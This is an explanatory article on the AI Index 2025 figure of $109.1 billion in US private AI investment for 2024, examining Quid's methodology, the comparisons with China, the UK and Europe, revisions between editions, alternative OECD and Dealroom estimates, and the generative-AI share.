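# The AI Index 2025 figure of $109.1 billion for US private AI investment in 2024

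## What the AI Index reported for 2024

In April 2025 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) reported that AI companies based in the United States attracted $109.1 billion of private investment in 2024. This was nearly 12 times China's total and 24 times the United Kingdom's. HAI listed the figure among the top takeaways of *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), its annual collection of statistics on AI research, business, policy and public opinion.

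The first AI Index came out in 2017. The eighth edition appeared on 7 April 2025, the same day as Stanford HAI's short summary, *AI Index 2025* (2025). A steering committee of experts from universities and industry leads the project. HAI writes the report for policymakers, executives, journalists, researchers and the general public, and much of its data comes from outside organisations. The investment figures are in Kariuki's (2025) chapter on the economy in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. They come from Quid, a data company that searches the profiles of more than eight million companies to find those working on AI.

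### Private and corporate investment

A young company that needs money for staff or computers usually raises it in funding rounds. In each round, it sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed valuation. If investors put $10 million into a company valued at $100 million after the investment, they own a tenth of it. Much of this money is venture capital, which comes from funds that invest in young, privately held companies and expect many of those investments to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. In February 2024, for example, the robotics start-up Figure AI raised $675 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion.

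Quid's category is somewhat wider than venture capital. It counts private placements, which Kariuki defines as private sales of newly issued securities to one investor or a selected group. The securities can be shares or debt. Buyers often get less than half of the company, but they can also gain control. "Private" refers to the sale, in which the company offers its securities to chosen investors and not to the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the next year's edition, gives venture capital and private equity funding as the typical cases. Both editions limit the private figures to AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million.

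Corporate AI investment is the larger total, and the two are easy to mix up. It consists of private investment plus three other kinds of deal:

- mergers and acquisitions, in which a buyer takes more than half of an existing company, as when the chipmaker AMD bought the European laboratory Silo AI for about $665 million in August 2024;
- minority stakes, in which a buyer takes less than half of the existing ownership;
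- public offerings, in which a company sells shares on a stock exchange, as the medical-data company Tempus AI did in June 2024, raising $410.7 million.

Worldwide corporate investment in AI totaled $252.33 billion in 2024. Private investment made up $150.79 billion of this and mergers and acquisitions $92.19 billion, leaving a little over $9 billion for the other two kinds of investment. The distinction matters when estimating how much AI companies had to spend, because the money in a private placement goes to the company, while in an acquisition it goes to the previous owners and may leave the company with no more to spend. The $109.1 billion figure covers only private investment, so it excludes acquisitions.

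### The figures by country

Kariuki puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109.08 billion for the United States, $9.29 billion for China and $4.52 billion for the United Kingdom. These figures match the published ratios, with US investment 11.7 times China's and 24.1 times the United Kingdom's. The United States had about 72% of the world total of $150.79 billion, China 6% and the United Kingdom 3%. Europe, including the United Kingdom, had $19.42 billion, or 13%.

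The 14 countries ranked behind the United States raised a combined $35.6 billion, about a third of the American total. Sweden came fourth with $4.34 billion, almost level with the United Kingdom, followed by Canada ($2.89 billion), France ($2.62 billion) and Germany ($1.97 billion).

Between 2023 and 2024, investment rose by 50.7% in the United States and by 60% in Europe, and fell by 1.9% in China. Kariuki reads the series as a sign that the gap between the United States and other regions is widening. The gap with China widened both in dollars and as a ratio. Working back from the growth rates, American companies raised about $72.4 billion in 2023 and Chinese companies about $9.5 billion, a ratio of 7.6 that rose to 11.7 in 2024. The gap with Europe grew in dollars, from about $60 billion to $90 billion, because Europe started from a much lower base, but Europe's faster growth reduced the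 ratio from about 6.0 to 5.6.

American investment in 2024 was 78.3% above its 2022 level, which implies about $61 billion in 2022, or 54% of that year's world total. The American share then rose to 69% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Companies in the rest of the world raised roughly $52 billion in 2022, $32 billion in 2023 and $42 billion in 2024. Their investment total therefore only partly recovered in 2024 from its fall in 2023, while American investment grew in both years.

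The present gap with China is recent. From 2013 to 2024, American AI companies raised $470.9 billion in private investment, Chinese companies $119.3 billion and British companies $28.2 billion. The American total was about four times the Chinese one, or 3.3 times without 2024, because that year accounted for 23% of the American total and only 8% of the Chinese one. A reader who knew only the 2024 ratio would badly underestimate how much Chinese companies had raised in earlier years. The American total was 16.7 times the British one, so 2024 was unusually lopsided in that comparison too, though by a smaller margin.

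The United States also led in the number of newly funded AI companies. Quid found 1,073 there in 2024, compared with 116 in the United Kingdom and 98 in China. The United Kingdom had more than China despite receiving about half the investment. Since 2013, however, China has had 1,605 newly funded AI companies and the United Kingdom 885, compared with 6,956 in the United States.

Another chart in the same chapter, which tracks the number of newly funded companies over time, gives different counts for 2024, with 1,143 for the United States and 109 for China. Both charts cite Quid as their source, and Kariuki does not reconcile them. In both charts the US count is between 10 and 11 times China's, so the comparison holds, but the third digit of any of these counts is not very reliable. Worldwide, the number of newly funded companies rose by only 8.4%, to 2,049, while the money invested rose by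 44.5%.

### The "26% growth" in the chapter's highlights

The chapter's first highlight is headed "Global private AI investment hits record high with 26% growth". Private investment did reach a record high, but the 26% (25.5% before rounding) is the growth in corporate investment, which rose from $201 billion in 2023 to $252.3 billion in 2024. Private investment grew by 44.5%, from $104.3 billion to $150.8 billion. The sentence under the heading gives the corporate total and the correct growth rate for private investment.

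The record, for its part, belongs to private investment alone:

| Worldwide, in billions of US dollars | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | 145.40 | 113.01 | 104.34 | 150.79 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 175.36 | 121.39 | 82.26 | 92.19 |
| Corporate AI investment (all four kinds) | 360.73 | 253.25 | 201.00 | 252.33 |

Corporate investment in 2024 was 30% below its 2021 peak and slightly below its 2022 level. Most of the drop since 2021 came from acquisitions, which were worth $83 billion less.

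Private investment reached a record in 2024, but it was only 3.7% above the 2021 total. The charts show no adjustment for inflation, and American consumer prices rose by much more than 3.7% over those three years, so investment was probably still higher in 2021 in real terms. Private investment clearly rose in 2024, after falling in both 2022 and 2023.

In its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI revised these 2024 totals up by $0.69 billion each, to $151.48 billion for private investment and $253.02 billion for corporate investment.

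### Investment relative to the size of the economy

A large economy normally has more companies raising money than a small one, and the published ratios don't adjust for this. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, allows a rough correction. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for United States* lists $28.75 trillion for 2024. The bank's matching series list $18.74 trillion (*Gross Domestic Product for China*), $3.69 trillion (*Gross Domestic Product for United Kingdom*) and $110.98 trillion (*Gross Domestic Product for World*). Dividing Quid's investment totals by these figures gives the following rates.

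| 2024 | Private AI investment | Investment per $1,000 of GDP | Share of world investment | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $109.08 billion | $3.79 | 72.3% | 25.9% |
| China | $9.29 billion | $0.50 | 6.2% | 16.9% |
| United Kingdom | $4.52 billion | $1.23 | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| World | $150.79 billion | $1.36 | 100% | 100% |
| World without the United States | $41.71 billion | $0.51 | 27.7% | 74.1% |

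Each published ratio is the product of two factors, the relative size of the economies and their relative AI investment per dollar of output. The American economy was 1.5 times as large as China's and attracted 7.7 times as much AI investment per dollar of output, which gives the ratio of 11.7. It was 7.8 times as large as the British economy and attracted 3.1 times as much per dollar, which gives 24.1. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors can be added, size accounts for about 65% of the gap with the United Kingdom and 17% of the gap with China. Relative to GDP, British companies raised about two and a half times as much as Chinese ones, although the published ratios put the United Kingdom twice as far behind the United States as China is.

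Put in dollars, Chinese companies would have raised about $71 billion in 2024 at the American rate, and British companies about $14 billion.

The choice of GDP series makes little difference. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* gives a slightly higher figure for US GDP, $29.30 trillion, which lowers the American rate from $3.79 to $3.72 per $1,000 of GDP. A more serious limit is that GDP measures a year's production, while a funding round transfers capital that a company may spend over several years and partly abroad. The rates therefore scale the totals but do not measure how much of a country's output went into AI.

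Relative to GDP, however, private AI investment in China was close to the average outside the United States in 2024, as the last row of the table shows. Chinese companies raised 50 cents per $1,000 of GDP, compared with an average of 51 cents for all companies outside the United States. The United Kingdom was well above that average, and the United States was the far outlier.

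## How Quid's data become a national total

The ratios and rates above depend on which companies Quid treats as AI companies and which of their deals it treats as private investment. Kariuki describes the method in an appendix, with material that Heather English and Hansen Yang prepared for Quid.

### From company profiles to a country's total

Quid starts from its index of company profiles, which it updates every week. The index covers listed and private companies, subsidiaries, and companies that have gone out of business. Including defunct companies keeps the totals for earlier years from shrinking as start-ups fail. For example, a start-up that raised $50 million in 2019 and closed in 2022 still counts toward the 2019 total.

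Quid gets its deal data from two commercial databases. It uses Capital IQ, S&P Global's database of company finances, by default, and fills gaps with Crunchbase, which specialises in start-ups. Crunchbase mainly adds young companies and their first funding rounds, which account for many deals but little money.

Quid identifies AI companies by searching business descriptions and websites for at least one of four terms: "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". A laboratory that trains large models matches, and so does an insurer that advertises an AI tool for handling claims. Quid's breakdown by field includes insurance, farming, retail, drones, and oil and gas. A company whose profile mentions only "computer vision" would not match. All four terms are English, so a Chinese company needs an English description that contains one of them. The appendix does not mention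 this, and it is unclear how much it lowers the Chinese total.

Any search of this kind involves judgement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, built its own dataset of AI investment up to 2019. It calls the definition of an AI company "inherently subjective" and says hype about AI makes it more uncertain. It counted nearly $40 billion of investment worldwide in 2019, including acquisitions, while Quid's series has $58 billion for the same year in private investment alone.

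The search selects companies, not projects, so a matched company's entire funding round counts. If a software company with a small AI team raises $200 million and spends $10 million of it on AI, the full $200 million goes into the total. But because Quid counts financing deals, the total leaves out data centres that large listed companies such as Microsoft and Google pay for out of revenue, even if all their capacity goes to AI.

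The $1.5 million threshold applies to what a company has raised over the whole period, so a small round counts if the company's other rounds bring its total to the threshold. The threshold affects the number of companies much more than the amount of money. Even a thousand excluded companies that had each raised the full $1.5 million in 2024 would add only $1.5 billion, or 1% of that year's world total. The appendix also mentions a limit of 7,000 companies per search, which concerns Quid's maps of similar companies. It evidently doesn't apply to the totals, since the data include more than 13,000 newly funded AI companies since 2013 in the 15 leading countries alone.

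Quid then selects the deals. Its definition of private investment includes debt. If an AI company sells notes to a few chosen lenders, Quid counts the notes in the same way as shares, although the company must repay them. Kariuki gives no split between debt and shares, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $109.1 billion was borrowed.

The definition also leaves out a kind of deal that became prominent in 2024, in which a company hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology. In March, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its models. In August, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, worth about $2.5 billion. Neither payment bought newly issued shares or debt, so neither fits the definition. Kariuki's timeline of the year lists both as acquisitions.

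The last step is to sort the companies by the country of their headquarters. If Japanese and Emirati funds back a company in California, the entire round counts as US investment, even if the company spends the money on a data centre in Norway. The appendix lists governments among the investors whose stakes Quid records, but Stanford HAI cautions in the 2026 edition that the data do not account for government-backed funding in countries such as China.

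### Deals without a known amount

Investors and companies do not always disclose the size of a round. Quid includes undisclosed rounds in its count of deals, but they add nothing to the investment total. The published average is consistent with this. Quid found 3,526 private investment deals worldwide in 2024, of which 207 had no disclosed amount. Dividing $150.79 billion by the other 3,319 deals gives $45.4 million, the average that Kariuki reports, while dividing by all 3,526 would give $42.8 million. The text is therefore slightly wrong to describe the average as total investment divided by the total number of deals.

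The same check works for 2023, when 3,297 deals with known amounts averaged $31.6 million. The number of these deals rose by less than 1% in 2024, so almost all of the 44.5% growth in private investment came from a larger average deal size.

The number of deals without a known amount fell from 680 in 2023 to 207 in 2024. These deals made up about 17% of all deals in both 2022 and 2023, and about 6% in both 2024 and 2025. This looks more like a change in how Quid or its suppliers handle such deals than a sudden openness among start-ups, though neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition explains it. The drop could make growth in 2024 look somewhat too high. If every missing amount had equalled that year's average, the total would rise by $21.5 billion for 2023 and $9.4 billion for 2024, and growth would be 27%. This is an extreme assumption, because very large rounds rarely stay secret.

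CSET estimated that counting deals without public values could double the size of the market it had measured in 2019. But its total included acquisitions, and it suspected that they accounted for much of the missing value. A gap that large is very unlikely for private investment in 2024, because 94% of those deals have known values.

### What the appendix leaves open

Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2025), a page that republishes some of the AI Index's series, warns that the source does not fully disclose its methodology or what it includes and excludes. For example, the appendix doesn't explain whether anyone checks that a company matched by the word "AI" works on AI, or how Quid recognises a single round that appears in Capital IQ and Crunchbase with different dates or amounts. It also gives no rule for a round that a company announces in one year and receives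 over several.

Our World in Data also warns that the data probably underestimate total AI investment, and that large one-off deals can distort a single year. A few very large rounds may explain why Sweden's total rose from $1.89 billion in 2023, as reported in the 2024 edition, to $4.34 billion in 2024, then fell to $0.97 billion in 2025. Kariuki names no company behind the 2024 figure, so a reader cannot check whether those rounds were really for AI. The American total is so large that any one company affects it much less.

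### Revisions between editions

Quid keeps adding companies to its database, and Kariuki notes that this sometimes raises the reported investment for particular years. Each edition of the AI Index therefore reflects the data Quid had at the time. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put 2023 investment at $67.22 billion for American companies and $7.76 billion for Chinese companies, a ratio of 8.7. Stanford HAI (2024) rounded this to "nearly nine times" in its article on the report.

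The growth rates in the 2025 edition, as calculated earlier, give a lower ratio for the same year.

| Billions of US dollars | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, in the 2024 edition | 67.2 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| 2023, implied by the 2025 edition | 72.4 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 2024, in the 2025 edition | 109.1 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| 2024, implied by the 2026 edition | 109.9 | 9.4 | 11.7 |

The revision raised the American figure for 2023 by about 8% and the Chinese one by 22%. The Chinese increase was only $1.7 billion, but on so small a base it was enough to lower the ratio of American to Chinese investment by more than a point. From one edition to the next, the headline ratio rose from 8.7 to 11.7, or by about a third. Within the 2025 edition, it rose from 7.6 to 11.7, or by more than half. The comparison within the 2025 edition is better because both years' figures come from the same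 database.

The world count of deals for 2023 grew by 338 between the two editions, and 304 of these were under $50 million. The number of deals above $1 billion stayed at nine. The additions were worth $8.35 billion, or 8.7% of the earlier world total. The 2025 edition also raised the totals for 2020, 2021 and 2022, but those for 2013 to 2019 stayed the same. Private investment in 2021 went from $132.4 billion to $145.4 billion.

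The 2026 edition barely changed the figures for 2024. Its growth rates imply $109.9 billion for the United States and $9.4 billion for China. Its cumulative totals imply a slightly lower American figure, about $109.6 billion, and the edition does not explain the difference. With either figure, US investment is 11.7 times China's. The 2024 comparison therefore changed much less in its first revision than the 2023 comparison did, although a later expansion of the database could still change it.

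### The OECD's figures

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, publishes separate estimates of venture capital investment in AI. Its deal data come from Preqin, a British private-capital data company. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, gives the OECD totals for 2012 to 2024 as $598.4 billion for the United States and $276.4 billion for China. The US total is 2.2 times China's, compared with 3.9 times in Quid's data for 2013 to 2024.

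The extra year explains almost none of this. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, AI companies worldwide raised only about $8.3 billion of venture capital in 2012. The two sources disagree mainly about China, where the OECD's total is 2.3 times as large as Quid's. The OECD's American total is 27% higher than Quid's and its British total 39% higher, so the ratio of American to British investment is similar in both sources, about 15 in the OECD's data and 17 in Quid's.

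They also differ for 2024. *AI 분야 글로벌 협력 현황 분석* (장 and 유, 2025), an analysis of international AI investment for South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, lists the OECD's yearly figures as of June 2025. In those figures, American companies raised $95.0 billion in 2024 and Chinese companies $17.0 billion, a ratio of 5.6. Two other publications using the OECD data are consistent with this. HolonIQ's *VC investment in artificial intelligence in the US and China, 2020-2024* (2025) shows US investment at more than five times China's. Asia Business Daily's *KCCI* (2025) reports that the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry put the American share of the 2024 total at 64.4%, the same as in the Korean institute's table.

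A third count comes from the data company Dealroom, which tracks "AI-first" companies. Startups Magazine's *AI investments surged 62% to $110 billion in 2024* (2025) reports Dealroom's figures.

| 2024, in billions of US dollars | United States | China | World | US–China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quid | 109.1 | 9.3 | 150.8 | 11.7 |
| Dealroom | 80.7 | 7.6 | 110 | 10.6 |
| OECD, from Preqin | 95.0 | 17.0 | 147.6 | 5.6 |

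Quid's and the OECD's world totals are within about 2% of each other, but their figures for China differ much more. Part of the reason is probably the choice of companies. The OECD's methodological note, *Preqin data*, describes a search that uses Preqin's industry labels and a longer list of keywords than Quid's, including techniques such as "neural network" and "reinforcement learning" and applications such as "computer vision", "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles". The last keyword could matter a great deal for China. Between 2012 and 2022, mobility and autonomous vehicles attracted $147.4 billion in AI venture capital, more than any other industry in the OECD data, and 94% of it went to American and Chinese companies. Some of the Chinese companies' profiles may have matched the OECD's list but not Quid's, but no published study compares the two sets company by company.

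The OECD counts a narrower range of deals than Quid. It includes venture capital but excludes mergers and purchases of existing shares. Quid's private placements can also include debt and private equity. Some of the OECD's published data replace missing amounts with a median value, whereas Quid leaves them blank.

Preqin's data also change over time. The OECD's world total for 2023 rose from $113.6 billion in June 2025 to $123.6 billion in January 2026, a revision about as large as Quid's for the same year. The OECD explains that many deals, particularly smaller ones, enter the data retroactively.

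The OECD's yearly figures also help to explain why its cumulative ratio is so low. In 2018 the two countries were almost level, with Chinese AI companies raising $37.4 billion and American ones $38.8 billion. By 2024 the Chinese figure had fallen by more than half and the American one had more than doubled. The American lead grew in both Quid's and the OECD's data. From 2023 to 2024, the ratio of American to Chinese investment rose from 7.6 to 11.7 in Quid's data and from 2.5 to 5.6 in the OECD's. The size of the lead is much less certain. In 2024 American AI companies raised between five and twelve times as much as Chinese ones, depending on the source.

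### The company's country and the investor's country

All of these ratios compare the money that companies received. The OECD also compares the money that each country's investors provided. When investors from several countries join a round, it divides the amount equally among the countries. A $90 million round with American, British and Japanese investors counts as $30 million for each country, regardless of how much each investor paid.

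| OECD data, in billions of US dollars | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, received by companies | 65.1 | 26.0 | 2.5 |
| 2023, provided by investors | 48.4 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| 2025, received by companies | 194 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| 2025, provided by investors | 124 | 17.2 | 7.2 |

In 2023 the choice made little difference to the ratio, because companies in both countries received much more than investors in those countries provided. American investors supplied $40.6 billion of the $65.1 billion that went to American companies, British investors $4.1 billion and Singaporean investors $3.7 billion. Another $6.1 billion had no identified country of origin. Chinese investors supplied about half of what Chinese companies received. Direct investment between the two countries had become very small by then. 장 and 유 show that American investment in Chinese AI companies fell from $7.2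 billion in 2021 to less than $0.7 billion in 2023.

By 2025, counting investment by the investor's country instead of the company's halved the ratio of US to Chinese investment. American companies received far more than American investors provided, while Chinese investors provided more than Chinese companies received. These figures are approximate because about $36 billion of that year's investment has no identified investor country. Even if all of it had come from Americans, the ratio by investor would be 9.3, well below the ratio of 14 by company.

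Quid's national totals count investment by the country of the company that receives the money. The $109.1 billion for 2024 therefore includes foreign investors' money in American companies and excludes American investors' money in foreign ones. The AI Index sometimes describes the totals as if they measured what each country's investors spent, as when Stanford HAI describes the United States in the 2026 edition as "committing 23 times more than China".

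## The generative-AI share and the largest funding rounds

Generative AI produces content such as text, images or code. Kariuki reports that companies working on it attracted $33.94 billion of private investment worldwide in 2024, 18.7% more than in 2023. This is 22.5% of the $150.79 billion of global private AI investment, not a part of the $109.1 billion that American AI companies raised.

American companies raised $29.04 billion of the generative AI total, or 86%. Chinese companies raised $2.11 billion, European companies $1.49 billion, and companies elsewhere $1.30 billion. The chapter's highlights put the American lead at $25.4 billion, which is the American total minus the Chinese and European totals combined. That lead grew by about 17% from $21.8 billion in 2023, slightly less than generative AI investment as a whole.

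Generative AI investment grew more slowly than investment in the rest of the field from 2023 to 2024, although another highlight is headed "Generative AI funding soars". The heading is fair compared with 2022, when generative AI investment was below $4 billion. The growth rate implies that generative AI companies raised about $28.6 billion in 2023, or 27% of that year's private AI investment. Their share fell by about five percentage points in 2024. Investment in all other AI companies rose by 54%, from about $76 billion to $117 billion, and this increase made up almost nine-tenths of the year's growth in private AI investment.

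### The search for generative AI companies

These shares depend on which companies count as generative AI companies. Quid ran a separate search for them, with the same $1.5 million threshold as for AI companies in general. It looked for the phrases "generative AI", "gen AI" and "generative artificial intelligence". Each phrase contains "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so a company that matches this search should also match the general one. The generative AI total should therefore be part of the larger total, and it makes sense to subtract it from that total.

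The search can misclassify companies because it relies on their choice of words. It would miss a generative-AI start-up whose profile mentions only "large language models" or "text-to-video software". It would also wrongly include an accounting-software company that advertises a "generative AI assistant".

Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026), which republishes Quid's series, warns that some companies may be misclassified. It mentions industry tags as well as keywords, although Kariuki's appendix lists only the three phrases. Its 2024 figures are lower than Kariuki's because it converts them to 2021 prices. No price index exists for what AI companies buy, so it adjusts for inflation using US consumer prices, which indicate what else the money could have bought.

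### Generative AI and the focus areas

Quid also divides private AI investment by focus area. Kariuki shows 25 of these areas, including robotics, insurance and farming. The largest in 2024 was "AI infrastructure/research/governance", with $37.27 billion, followed by data management and processing with $16.59 billion and medical and health care with $10.80 billion. Kariuki attributes the first category's size to large investments in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These companies make the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, so most people would call them generative AI companies.

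Yet this one category is larger than the whole generative AI total of $33.94 billion, so at least $3.3 billion of it must have gone to companies that the generative AI search did not find. The true amount is probably much higher, since some of the generative AI total presumably went to companies in other focus areas, such as content creation or customer support. Part of the difference may be investment in companies that supply AI developers without making generative AI, such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI and raised $1.1 billion in May 2024.

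The focus areas and the generative AI total divide the same money in two ways, so adding them would count any company in both groups twice. The sum would be $71.2 billion, or nearly half of all private AI investment. Kariuki does not give the overlap, and it is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are in both groups.

The amounts for the 25 focus areas add up to $123.8 billion, $27 billion less than the world total. The difference may have gone to companies that fit none of the categories, or to companies outside the 7,000 that Quid can place on one of its maps. Shares of the total based on the focus areas are therefore less reliable than the country totals.

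### The American lead without generative AI

Excluding generative AI barely changes the ratio of American to Chinese private AI investment in 2024. American companies raised 11.7 times as much as Chinese companies overall, and 11.1 times as much outside generative AI ($80.0 billion compared with $7.2 billion). The two ratios are close because generative AI made up a similar share of private AI investment in both countries, 27% in the United States and 23% in China.

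Generative AI matters more for the comparison with Europe, where it made up only 8% of private AI investment. Excluding generative AI lowers the ratio of US to European investment from 5.6 to 4.5.

The search could distort this calculation by missing generative-AI developers. If it missed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the $80.0 billion that American companies raised outside generative AI would include those three developers' largest rounds of 2024, which came to $16.6 billion. Removing that money would leave $63.4 billion, still 8.8 times the Chinese figure. The search could have missed Chinese developers as well, and removing their rounds would push the ratio back up. The American lead in 2024 therefore extended beyond a few chatbot makers to the many other kinds of companies that Quid counts.

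### The largest rounds of 2024

Large deals accounted for much of the money. Quid found 15 private investment deals above $1 billion worldwide in 2024, up from nine in 2023. Deals between $500 million and $1 billion rose from nine to 20. The number of known deals under $50 million stayed at 2,945, so the increase in average deal size came from larger deals.

The AI Index does not include Quid's list of deals, so readers cannot see which 15 these were. But the chapter's timeline of events, which the AI Index steering committee selected, includes four very large investments in American companies.

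| Company | Date announced | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| Anthropic (from Amazon) | 22 November 2024 | $4 billion | not given |
| Databricks | 17 December 2024 | $10 billion | $62 billion |
| xAI | 23 December 2024 | $6 billion | over $40 billion |

These four deals total $26.6 billion, or 24% of the $109.1 billion, and the companies announced all of them in less than 12 weeks. If Quid counted the four at their announced amounts, the 15 largest deals must have been worth at least $37.6 billion, since each of the other 11 was above $1 billion. That is a quarter of the world total, although the 15 were fewer than one in 200 of the deals with known amounts.

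O'Brien (2024) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding* that the venture capital firm Thrive Capital led OpenAI's round, and that Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank took part. The venture capital tracker PitchBook ranked it as the largest round in 17 years that did not include money from a single wealthy company. Anthropic's $4 billion came from Amazon alone and brought Amazon's total investment in the company to $8 billion. The timeline lists it as a partnership rather than as funding. Without the deal list, there is no way to tell whether Quid counted it as a private placement or assigned the full amount to 2024.

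xAI's round brought the company's total funding to $12 billion. The smallest of the four investments, Amazon's, was still worth nearly twice as much as all the private investment in Chinese generative AI companies that year.

Databricks sells software that companies use to gather and analyse data. Garfinkle (2024), in *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi on raising $10 billion, fighting for AI talent*, called the company's $10 billion round one of the largest venture capital fundings ever. The round exceeded the $9.29 billion that all Chinese AI companies combined raised in 2024.

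This comparison uses the announced amount, though. Databricks (2024) said on 17 December that it had completed $8.6 billion of the $10 billion, and Databricks (2025) announced the final closing on 22 January. If Quid counted only the $8.6 billion for 2024, the round was slightly smaller than the Chinese total. The January announcement also included $5.25 billion of new debt. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Caps $15 Billion Fundraise With Meta as New Investor* (2025) combined the round and the debt to report a total of more than $15 billion. Quid may count the debt as private investment too, but probably toward 2025.

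It is also unclear how much of the $10 billion was for AI. Databricks calls itself "the Data and AI company", which is enough to match Quid's general search, so all the money Quid recorded for the round would count as AI investment. The company said it would spend the money on new AI products, acquisitions and international expansion. However, it described the financing as "expected non-dilutive", meaning that existing owners' percentage stakes should not shrink. A company that sells new shares can normally prevent that only by buying back or cancelling others, which suggests that some of the money went to existing shareholders.

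### Generative AI in 2025

Private investment in generative AI grew much faster in 2025 than investment in the rest of the field. Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026 reports $170.87 billion worldwide, or 49.6% of all private AI investment. American companies raised $163.64 billion of this, or 96%. European companies raised $3.21 billion, and Chinese companies raised $1.48 billion, about 30% less than the 2025 edition reported for them in 2024.

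Repeating the calculation without generative AI gives a different answer from the year before.

| Private investment, in billions of US dollars | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 2024 | 29.0 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| Other AI, 2024 | 80.0 | 7.2 | 11.1 |
| Generative AI, 2025 | 163.6 | 1.5 | 111 |
| Other AI, 2025 | 122.2 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

Outside generative AI, investment grew by just over 50% in both countries, and the ratio between them barely changed. The overall ratio doubled to 23, and on these figures generative AI accounts for essentially all of the increase. Generative AI accounted for very little of the American lead in 2024 but about half of the ratio in 2025.

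This happened even though generative AI start-ups' share of newly funded AI companies fell from 10.4% in 2024 (214 of 2,049) to 8.9% in 2025 (311 of 3,499). Much of the money went to a few established developers. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September at a valuation of $183 billion. Each of these rounds was larger than the $12.41 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised that year. OpenAI's round equals 24% of the American generative AI total, assuming that Quid's search found the company and that Quid assigned the full amount to 2025.

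Worldwide, the number of deals above $1 billion rose from 15 to 28. Companies in California raised $218 billion, about three-quarters of all private AI investment in the United States.

The largest focus area, now named "AI infrastructure/models/research/governance", grew to $143.2 billion. Stanford HAI cautions that the category combines several kinds of work and does not measure any one of them precisely. Unlike in 2024, it was smaller than the generative AI total.

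The 2026 edition's growth rate for generative AI investment does not fit well with the previous edition's total. Stanford HAI writes that this investment grew by "over 200%", and its online summary, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), repeats the figure. But growth from $33.94 billion to $170.87 billion is about 400%. Growth of just over 200% would put the 2024 total close to $57 billion, or 38% of that year's private AI investment instead of 22.5%.

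The phrase may simply be cautious, or Quid may have reclassified companies. If a company started to call itself a generative AI company in 2025, its earlier funding rounds could have moved into that category too. That would raise the generative AI total for 2024 without changing the total for all AI companies, which Quid barely revised. Generative AI would then explain more of the American lead in 2024 than the calculation above suggests, unless the reclassified money was split between the two countries in about the same proportion as the rest. The 2025 calculation would not change, because all of its figures come from the 2026 edition.

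## How the figure was read as a measure of the US–China race

Officials, journalists and researchers drew different conclusions from the ratio of American to Chinese private investment. Some took it as evidence of a large and growing American lead. Others argued that it exaggerated the lead, because Chinese governments also invested heavily in AI. Others accepted the lead in investment but pointed out that the best Chinese models were almost as good as the best American ones.

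### A growing American lead

A White House report supported Kariuki's view that the gap was widening. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published by the Council of Economic Advisers in January 2026, examined whether AI could lead some economies to pull away from the rest, as industrialising countries did during the Industrial Revolution. The Council ranked the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, with China second and the European Union third. For private investment in 2024, it cited $109 billion for the United States and $9 billion for China.

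The Council presented these figures as evidence that American companies lead in AI research and development, which Quid does not measure. A company can spend money from a funding round on research, advertising or buying a competitor.

Elsewhere in the same report, the Council puts American private investment in 2024 at $94 billion, which is the $109.1 billion figure in 2021 prices. The Council took it from Our World in Data, which adjusts Quid's series for US inflation (*Global total private investment in AI*, 2025). The US consumer price index averaged 271.0 in 2021 and 313.7 in 2024, and multiplying $109.08 billion by 271.0/313.7 gives $94.2 billion. The same adjustment lowers the Chinese figure to $8.0 billion, so the ratio of American to Chinese investment stays at 11.7.

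The Council's chart gives its units only as billions of dollars, so a reader could easily mistake the two figures for competing estimates. The text also gives the $94 billion alongside the $252 billion of global corporate investment, which is in 2024 prices and includes acquisitions. Dividing the first figure by the second would give an American share of 37%, although American companies received 72% of private investment.

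The case that the US lead was growing became stronger in 2025. Stanford HAI reports private investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Investment grew by 160% in the United States and by 32% in China, and the dollar gap rose from about $100 billion to $273 billion.

Early figures for 2026 show rapid growth in both countries. Lee (2026) reports in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter, 185% more than a year earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in the same quarter, according to PitchBook. That is more than ten times the Chinese total and 60% of what Quid counted for all American AI companies in 2025. The Chinese and American figures come from different datasets and cover a single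 quarter, so they do not give a reliable ratio for 2026.

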